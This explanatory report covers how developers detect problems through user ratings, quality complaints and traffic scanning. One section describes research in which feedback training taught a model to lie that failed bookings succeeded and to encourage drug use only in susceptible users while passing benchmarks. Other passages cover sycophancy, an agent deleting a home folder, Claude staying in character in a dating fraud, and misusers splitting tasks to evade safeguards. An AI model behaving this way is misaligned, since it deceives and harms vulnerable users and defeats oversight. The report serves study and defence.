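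Sharma and colleagues found that people had begun to rate more conversations about personal subjects, but the share with disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate it. The researchers also suggest that, as models improve, users send less feedback about basic failures, so harmful conversations make up a larger share of the rest.

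As a hypothetical example of this last effect, suppose a developer receives 100 complaints a month, 90 about a model's lack of ability and 10 about harm. If a better model cuts the complaints about ability to 40, the 10 complaints about harm rise from 10% to 20% of the total, even though the new model is as harmful as the old one.

The effect was probably weaker in the real data, because most of the ratings were thumbs-ups. If the number of thumbs-ups had stayed constant and approval had risen from 75.7% to 83.7% only because there were fewer thumbs-downs, the total number of ratings would have fallen by about 10%. An unchanged number of risky conversations would then have gone from, say, 5% of the total to 5.5%. For their share to double, about half of all ratings would have had to disappear, including many thumbs-ups, so fewer complaints about ability could not have caused a doubling alone.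 Many thumbs-ups could have disappeared if people stopped giving them to code that worked, and software did decline as a share of rated conversations.

A developer could largely avoid this problem by counting risky rated conversations per million total conversations. The published data don't allow this, because the researchers sampled about 42,857 ratings from each full month, regardless of that month's total. Changes in who chose to rate would affect even this count.

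The researchers also looked at whether subjects became more popular as conversations about them became more disempowering. In mental health and psychology, the monthly correlation was 0.92. This is weak evidence that users liked the change, because any two quantities that rise over the same 14 months will be correlated. In software development it was −0.92, which may only mean that the subject's share was falling during the same period.

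### How often people rate, and which people

Published figures on how often users give ratings come from products other than Claude and vary widely. Nam and colleagues found that users of a coding assistant at Google rated 0.6% of turns. About 2% of conversations there contained a rating. Visitors to BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, gave ratings far more often. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), they liked 3.4% to 4.0% of its messages, depending on the size of the model, and disliked about 3%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that in data Meta collected from August to November 2022, 31% of users gave at least one rating and 19% of conversations contained one. People who try out an experimental chatbot probably expect to judge it, which may explain why they rate more often than programmers who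 want to get on with their work.

Few of the dislikes concerned safety. In the later BlenderBot data, users disliked 2.2% of messages and marked 0.1% as inappropriate, which is about one dislike in twenty. Most of the others were for messages that made no sense or were off topic. Likes were less reliable than dislikes. Meta paid people to judge rated messages from the smaller model, and these reviewers disagreed with 30% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes.

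In the *Constraining Participation* survey, 53% of the roughly 400 ChatGPT users who said they had used the thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with Google's 2%. People may overstate how often they give feedback, and those who answer surveys are probably more willing than most to rate a chatbot. Only 32 respondents said they gave feedback to express social or ethical concerns, compared with 94 who wanted to comment on their particular use.

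Suppose Claude had 100 million conversations a day and users rated 2% of them, as at Google. At the December rate, about 1,500 of the 2 million rated conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion. If users approved of these conversations at the average rate, about 300 of them would have a thumbs-down, out of about 400,000 thumbs-downs in total.

Such cases are probably more common in rated conversations than in ordinary ones. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% of rated interactions in August 2025, compared with 0.048% of ordinary conversations that December. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates between the two datasets, and the months differ, but a twentyfold gap suggests that the conversations people rate are far from a random sample. Anthropic says users are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful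 or very bad, and a user who believes Claude has uncovered a conspiracy against them might well consider that conversation very helpful.

Developers can get more feedback by making it easier to give. In *Feedback by Design*, participants gave significantly more feedback, and more useful feedback, to a chatbot with built-in feedback aids than to ordinary ChatGPT, though it took them more effort. This should help with faults that users can see, but a user who is happy with an answer that left them with a false belief would still give positive feedback.

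### Using the conversation and ignoring the thumb

A rating on Claude.ai also shares the conversation with Anthropic, and the conversation may contain evidence that the rating lacks. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) describes how the company used such conversations to test new models for sycophancy.

The company began with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude and 9% when the user did not. Pushback is a kind of feedback, and here it seems to have made Claude's answers worse. The user may still have been happier with those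 answers, in which case a later thumbs-up would hide both the objection and the fact that Claude gave in to it.

For the test, Anthropic selected conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic. It gave a new model part of each conversation, presented the earlier replies as the new model's own, and graded what it wrote next. The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

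Like OpenAI's graded A/B tests for GPT-5, this method can catch flattery that the user enjoyed. But the grader was also a Claude model, so it may share some of the blind spots of the models it grades. Anthropic had trained the new models on invented scenarios built from the same patterns of pushback. Because many other things had also changed between versions, Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much that training contributed. The test also includes only rated conversations.

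### Models that learn whom to manipulate

The people who rated Claude were judging an existing model. If a developer trains a model on such ratings, the model may learn which users will reward bad behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), about five months before OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

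The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Over several rounds, the model talked to simulated users, other language models generated those users' reactions, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely. In one setting, users wanted help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see whether the booking had gone through, so the model learned to tell them that it had. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs and approved of answers that encouraged them to give in, which the model learned to do within a few rounds.

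Realistically, not everyone would approve of such encouragement, so the researchers made only some users susceptible. Conversations with these users began with a description implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened with other wordings of the description, including ones that did not say these users were gullible.

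Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead of lying, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

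A model of this kind would also corrupt the ratings a developer might use to detect it. Suppose 1,000 users tempted by drugs ask a chatbot for advice, and 20 of them approve only of encouragement while the other 980 approve only of good advice. The table compares three chatbots, again with invented figures.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Thumbs-ups from the 980 | Thumbs-ups from the 20 | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
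| Gives everyone good advice | 980 | 0 | 98% |
| Encourages everyone | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 980 | 20 | 100% |

The chatbot that singles out susceptible users gets the best score, so it would win an A/B test against the safe one. It also gets no thumbs-downs for anyone to investigate, while the safe chatbot gets 20, all for good advice. Training on those 20 would make the safe chatbot more like the manipulative one.

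Public complaints would help less than they did with GPT-4o, whose flattery was obvious once people compared transcripts. If a susceptible user's sister posted his conversation online, most people who put his questions to the chatbot would get sensible advice and might conclude that the transcript was a fake or a fluke. The developer's testers could easily make the same mistake.

Williams and colleagues recommend closely examining outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training. In their therapy setting, another language model could recognise the harmful answers when shown them, but it often failed when the manipulation was subtler, as in the booking task. A developer could also compare how the model treats different kinds of user, since an average over all users can hide how it treats 2% of them.

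The experiments used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and no real users. The descriptions also made susceptible people easier to identify than they usually are in real life, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations may learn as much about its users over time. Williams and colleagues argue that the danger exists even if real feedback is exploitable in only a small minority of cases. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real people about whether answers were correct.

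Later evidence supports parts of this argument. OpenAI said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, though towards users in general. The Claude study found that some real users gave high ratings to conversations that had apparently left them with false beliefs, so the exploitable feedback that Williams and colleagues had to simulate does exist. The study did not test whether any version of Claude had learned to target such users.

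## Complaints about Claude's quality in 2025 and 2026: real faults amid noise

For weeks in the late summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse, and both times they were right. The faults were in quality, mostly bad code and forgetfulness, rather than safety. They are relevant here because Anthropic published unusually full accounts of how users' reports slowly led to the causes.

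### August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, attributes Claude's quality problems to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model, which had not changed.

The longest-lasting bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another bug, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks Claude's next token (a word or piece of a word). The rewrite exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates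 code for the chips, and this fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the options.

Anthropic began to fix the routing after 30 days. It removed the bug behind the stray characters after eight days, and the token bug after about nine days in one model and seventeen in another.

Users had begun complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Suppose that users dislike 5% of Claude's answers on an ordinary day and 30% of those from the wrong servers (both figures are invented). In early August, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the share of disliked answers would have risen from 5% to 5.2%. Complaints would have grown by about 4%, which is easily lost in daily swings. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the share would have reached 9% and complaints would have grown by 80%.

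The reports also contradicted each other. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's next requests usually did too, so some people repeatedly got poor responses while their colleagues noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud, fewer than one in 200,000 requests to Claude was affected. Three bugs were producing different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random deterioration.

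Anthropic's tests did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations. If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. On the invented figures above, the early routing bug would have lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

Engineers also could not freely read the bad conversations, because Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when staff may look at users' exchanges with Claude, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. Someone who complained on Reddit without pressing the thumbs-down button did not give engineers the conversation they needed to reproduce the fault. Anthropic did not propose dropping the controls, which protect users, but promised better tools for investigating feedback within them.

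By late August, complaints were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but staff did not connect the spike with that day's server change, which had seemed routine. Reports became more useful once engineers knew what to look for. After finding the token bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, they noticed that users were describing problems with Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, and they reversed the change there too. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits "detailed community reports" with helping to isolate the bugs.

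### March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the next round of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
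| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium partly because users had complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, so anyone watching only the telemetry on that setting might have concluded that they were content.

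The reasoning bug came from an attempt to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate complaints from some users that they were reaching their usage limits too soon.

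The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

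Anthropic called these resumed sessions a corner case. A tester who always starts a new session would never encounter the bug, but some heavy users routinely worked in resumed ones. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones.

The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Small tests can easily miss a drop of this size. If it was three percentage points and the model normally passes about 80% of tasks, the model would need to attempt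 about 1,400 tasks with the instruction and 1,400 without it before the gap reached two standard errors. Fewer would be enough if it attempted the same tasks both times.

The dates in the table also show that complaints can peak when the current software has none of the known faults. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three problems was present in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code. Yet *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the anger at its height on 14 April. Presumably, some users were running old versions and others were describing the previous fortnight. An engineer who assumed that every complaint was about that day's software would have searched for a fault that was no longer there.

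### Evidence from a user's own logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, provided the most substantial outside evidence. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had moved from reading files before changing them to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

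Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered her on Hacker News in early April. He said that Claude Code had stopped displaying Claude's reasoning, so an analysis of saved sessions could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He attributed other effects to the lower default effort and to a February change that let the model decide how long to think. When users said that Claude was rushing even on high effort, he asked them for examples so that his team could check whether the behaviour was a fault or "within variance". One user posted five report numbers. The reasoning bug was active at the time, and Anthropic fixed it within days.

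Cherny's objection weakens the finding about shallow reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files before editing, since those actions stayed visible. The dates only partly fit Anthropic's account, because Laurenzo put much of the loss of reasoning in late February, before any of the three changes in the table. She also believed that Anthropic was reducing reasoning when its servers were busy, which the company denies. Her logs are stronger evidence that something changed than of what caused it.

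Few users could have done the same analysis. Laurenzo warned that Claude Code deletes old logs after a few weeks by default, leaving people with "only memories to go off of".

Anthropic's early replies may have discouraged some reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. One engineer said the experience made people question the quality of their own work. Users who doubt their own work may stop reporting problems and rewrite their prompts instead.

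### Waves with no known cause

Anthropic had some reason to be sceptical, because users had also complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison quotes, that every server was loading exactly the same model files as at launch and that the company had not changed the settings.

Four months later, many people agreed with a Reddit post claiming that Claude had "absolutely got dumbed down recently". The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that an initial investigation found no widespread problem, and that Anthropic said it had changed neither the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model nor the systems that ran it. After similar complaints in April, some users had said that performance was back to normal.

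In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from later in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive said such complaints were "constant" for every major company's models, even though the models mostly did not change. He suggested that small differences in wording can produce very different answers, and that people notice a model's limits more as their excitement fades.

These denials deserve some weight, but less than they might have seemed to at the time. Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 even though the model had not changed then either. Anthropic's evaluations missed real faults for weeks in that case, so an initial investigation that found nothing in 2024 can't rule out a small fault.

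OpenAI had a similar experience in autumn 2025, when users increasingly reported that Codex, its coding assistant, had declined. The company assigned a team to investigate full time, and OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no "conclusive large issue" but some smaller ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised long sessions to save space, and it was doing this more often. A bug that made it switch languages in mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, which made its work harder.

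The team had also missed a fault that an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. In versions of Codex from 1 October 2025, a security measure silently removed settings that some programs need to find fast mathematical libraries. One test calculation took eleven times as long as it should have. He sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements on 8 January 2026, and the company merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the first affected release. The fault affected only certain set-ups and began after the first complaints, so it can't explain all of the complaints. But it may well have affected some of the people whose reports had seemed to lead nowhere.

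### Rising standards and contagious complaints

Users can become less satisfied with a model that stays exactly the same. The best evidence comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, who studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, the site later called LM Arena. Visitors vote without knowing which models they are judging, and they can reject both answers as bad. The researchers used only pairs of models that had not changed. In their simple model, a visitor rejects both answers when

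max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*

where *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ are the perceived quality of the two answers and *r* is the lowest quality the visitor will accept. If *r* rises, more people reject both answers even though the answers are as good as before.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It also rose among votes from the same person, or at least the same internet address. People who first voted in 2024 were harsher from the start than those who first voted in 2023. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so voters had not become worse at telling the answers apart. The share of "both are bad" votes still rose when Chen and colleagues controlled for the difficulty and subject of the prompts, so harder questions do not seem to fully explain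 the rise.

The voters didn't know which models they were judging, so rumours about a particular product can't explain the trend. But the trend is too gradual to explain a sudden wave of complaints. A rise of 1.71 percentage points on a base of 17.1% increases rejections by about a tenth in a month, whereas complaints about Claude or Codex multiplied within weeks.

Social contagion could account for the speed. Every model makes mistakes, and when a popular post claims that a model has got worse, users may see their latest bad answer as part of a decline and reply to say so. If the post makes them twice as likely to notice a mistake and five times as likely to report it, reports rise tenfold while the failure rate stays the same. On OpenAI's forum, the thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* contains replies such as "Me too" and one from a user glad not to be "the only one". But a developer can't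 take such replies as evidence of a false alarm, because people wrote much the same in April 2026, when Claude Code had been faulty.

The experimental evidence on expectations is mixed. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who used a sham AI believed it had helped them, although their performance did not improve. But in *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), participants who were told that a sham AI would make them worse at a task still expected to do well. An experimenter's description may be less persuasive than hundreds of angry colleagues, and neither study tested how complaints spread online.

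Overall sentiment is also a poor indicator of faults. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) found that 38% of Reddit posts about AI systems were negative and 20% were positive, so many negative posts are normal. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, even though that period includes the three infrastructure bugs.

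On 16 April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentioned the theory that users were simply getting used to Claude. Anthropic published the actual causes of the complaints a week later. The theory had been reasonable, and Chen and colleagues later found good evidence for the general effect.

Outsiders could settle some of these disputes by testing the model directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of repeatedly requesting a single token from a model and checking whether the average probabilities it gives to possible tokens change over time. The method can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It would show that the model had changed, but not whether it had become worse. It would also have missed the Claude Code faults of 2026,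 which were outside the model and did not affect direct access to it.

### Which reports helped

Persistent complaints got Anthropic to investigate in 2025, but they didn't identify a cause. To find one, engineers needed details that connected a bad answer to a particular change. In 2026 Anthropic credited people who had used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. An example can make a big difference. OpenAI fixed the Codex library fault a day after receiving one.

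Reports that include a time and a version number help rule out causes. If someone's sessions went wrong on 20 March, the reasoning bug of 26 March was not responsible. Users often don't know which server or experimental setting they had, so the developer has to record it. During its investigation, OpenAI rebuilt the Codex feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

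User reports are also more informative when the symptom is distinctive. Thai characters in an English answer are hard to mistake for normal variation in quality, whereas "less intelligent" could describe almost anything. Anthropic removed the bug that caused the characters in eight days but took 30 days to start fixing the routing. The comparison is slightly unfair because the investigation was already starting when the characters appeared.

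### Faults that are rarer and harder to see

Faulty code is close to the best case for user reports, because the users are often experts, the code fails when they run it, and they can retry the same task. Many also use the tool all day and know how it used to behave. Even so, the faults lasted between four days and five weeks.

A safety fault can be much rarer and still be noticed quickly if it is dramatic. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated what it called "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), most cases involved users who had given Codex full access to their computers without its usual protections. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. A handful of reports was enough because people don't normally lose their files, so there was little background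 noise.

Subtler faults have neither advantage. If an update made Claude slightly more willing to confirm a user's false suspicions about their family, no program would crash, and the user might be pleased with the answer, as many were in Sharma and colleagues' ratings data. A worried relative who complained would probably have no version number and no way to repeat a long conversation. The user would also have good reason not to share such a private conversation, and engineers might not be able to read it unless the user did.

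In automated work, no user is there to notice a fault. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who pointed out that people can correct for a drop in quality as they work, but that in automated pipelines the drop goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". If an agent skipped a security check without saying so, it could take even longer for anyone to notice.

For faults like these, Anthropic's changes to its testing are more promising than better ways of collecting complaints. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more staff use the exact public version, and test continuously on the systems that serve real users. Anthropic could add safety tests to this routine. A short instruction unintentionally lowered coding performance, and another could just as easily change how Claude responds to someone in a crisis, long after the model passed its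 release tests.

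## Scanning Claude's traffic: misuse that no user reports

A spammer who gets good spam from a chatbot has no reason to complain to its developer, and neither does someone who is happy with a harmful answer, like many of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude ratings. Victims of misuse often can't complain to the developer either, because they don't know which model was involved, or that one was involved at all. To learn about such cases, the developer has to search the traffic.

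Claude's users send millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read, and many of them are private. Anthropic therefore relies on two kinds of automated search. Its classifiers check conversations for harms the company has defined in advance. Since 2024 it has also used Clio, which sorts conversations by topic so that staff can look for patterns nobody had thought to define.

### How Clio works

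Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Clio also records simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
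3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of groups. It starts with one centre point per group, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. Claude looks at a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings.
5. Staff browse the groups on a map or in a tree. They can colour them by language, by growth or by how often the safety classifiers flagged them.

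For general research, Clio discards groups of conversations from only a few accounts and removes summaries that contain private information. Anthropic switches these protections off for safety work, where it needs to trace a group back to particular accounts, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 100 million would cost about $49,000 at the same rate. Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But sorting conversations by subject is easier than finding misuse that someone is trying to hide.

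### Harmless conversations from suspicious accounts

The best-known discovery is a spam network that Anthropic found in late September 2024, according to its short research summary, *Clio* (2024). Many accounts were asking Claude for keywords on the same topic that would help web pages rank highly in search engines. Any website owner might ask for that, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, based on interviews with the researchers, explains that popular subjects on Clio's map tend to link to one another, while the spam network stood apart. Staff then examined the accounts by hand, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

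Suppose 50 ordinary users in a sample of a million conversations ask for keywords about garden sheds. If a spammer's accounts add 1,000 such requests, the group grows to 21 times its normal size, though someone who read only one of the requests would see nothing wrong with it. Varying the wording would get the spammer past a filter that looks for particular phrases, but Clio would still group the requests because they mean nearly the same thing.

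In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic also found accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. Tests before release could hardly have revealed the spam network or the resellers, because the problem was who was using Claude and how, and Claude's individual answers may have been acceptable.

Tamkin and colleagues also present Clio as a way to find "unknown unknowns", but the evidence for this is thinner. Anthropic used it to watch for unexpected harms after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. It says the results helped it improve its safeguards, but doesn't say which new harms it found. Before that year's American elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work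 that its rules already banned, such as writing campaign material. In the published examples, Clio mostly found familiar kinds of abuse that the existing filters had missed.

### What the classifiers got wrong

Classifiers suit the opposite case, where the developer knows what it is looking for and wants to check every conversation. Their main difficulty is that misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of 100 million daily conversations is misuse, and that a classifier catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 1% of everything else (all invented figures). It would flag 9,000 cases of misuse and about a million harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

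Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for both kinds of error. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, they compared the average score with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounted for about half (0.71 squared) of the variation between groups in the other.

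The groups on which the two measures disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's rules covered them. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications, probably because CVs contain many personal details, and programming questions related to security. They wrongly flagged some conversations about Dungeons & Dragons too, apparently because the players were listing their characters' weapons and attacks. Platformer reports that Anthropic refined its classifiers after learning about these conversations.

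Some conversations in that group may have been acceptable, so the 31% figure doesn't establish that the classifiers missed 69% of the harmful role-play. Claude may also have refused the user's requests in the conversations that the classifiers missed.

The comparison also treats Claude's concern score as correct, so it can't reveal a kind of harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss. Averaging hides isolated cases as well. If 499 conversations in a group score 1 and one scores 5, the group's average is 1.008.

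### How developers noticed more recent misuse

The Clio results are two years old. Most of the newer public evidence comes from threat reports, in which developers describe people they have banned. OpenAI has published these since early 2024 and Anthropic since March 2025. Google has published a tracker of attempts to copy its models by training on their answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion). Anthropic attributes seven of these discoveries to its own detection systems or investigations. It learned of the other two from outside tips, even though both operations had used Claude. One tip came from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other came from OpenAI, which had seen banned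 users return to its platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise describes a case that started with a lead from Meta.

One of Anthropic's biology cases began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised its location and used a service that kept no record of conversations. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running. The company banned the accounts that month, but the operator returned within days and soon began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

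Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and their work might have helped with vaccines. The block alone showed only that the classifier worked, but Anthropic investigated further. The investigators found later material from the same project, which suggested that the research had gone beyond a proposal, though they could not see how far.

A dating fraud shows that misuse may leave little evidence for a classifier to detect. A company in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions given to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the scheme to profit from it. In a few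 of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning, including when people disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. Anthropic's account doesn't include how it first noticed the operation, when the operation began or how much money the victims lost.

In the third case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The first request would have counted as a successful refusal, and OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user came back.

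The user's other reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. At least one operation in the reports dated from 2023. OpenAI found online posts that matched several of the claims but could not confirm the size of the whole effort. The material about Takaichi had attracted almost no attention.

### What telemetry can't show

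Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If Anthropic runs it on 1 million of a day's 100 million conversations, one request for help with a terrible crime has a 1% chance of being in the sample. If the request is sampled, Clio will probably group it with several hundred similar-looking conversations and give the group a title that describes what most of them have in common. A classifier that checks every conversation has a better chance of catching the request, provided somebody anticipated the crime.

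Intent is hard to judge even when every word is available. Another researcher described in Anthropic's 2026 report used Claude to study venoms and design new molecules from them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the work could have helped produce a paralysing agent. Anthropic's biology classifier let the work through by design, because its purpose was to stop novices from making known weapons. The case looked suspicious mostly because of facts outside the science, such as the researcher's location and the state programme behind the work.

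Most of the harm also happens outside the developer's platform. Anthropic says it can no longer see an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then depends on public posts and other companies' data. OpenAI's best evidence about one romance scam in Cambodia was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and workers in a scam centre might well exaggerate to their managers.

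Splitting a task into small pieces makes misuse harder to recognise. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a developer of spying software, but its safeguards were less reliable when the same person spread the work over many smaller sessions. An investigator could in principle put the sessions back together, but that is much harder when the pieces go to different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) noted that the people OpenAI banned increasingly seemed to be using several models. The dating company used Claude for conversation, another developer's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures.

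Telemetry may also point to the wrong person. In spring 2026, a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners.

Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio even for safety investigations. A classifier can still block these customers' requests as they arrive, but nobody can search past requests for a pattern. The agreements protect legitimate secrets, which is why the biology platform chose such a service, but Anthropic now argues that providers of advanced biology models need to retain some data.

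The largest gap is in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer receives no conversations from these copies and can't ban anyone from using them. The OpenAI user in the Takaichi case described operations that relied on locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the surveillance.

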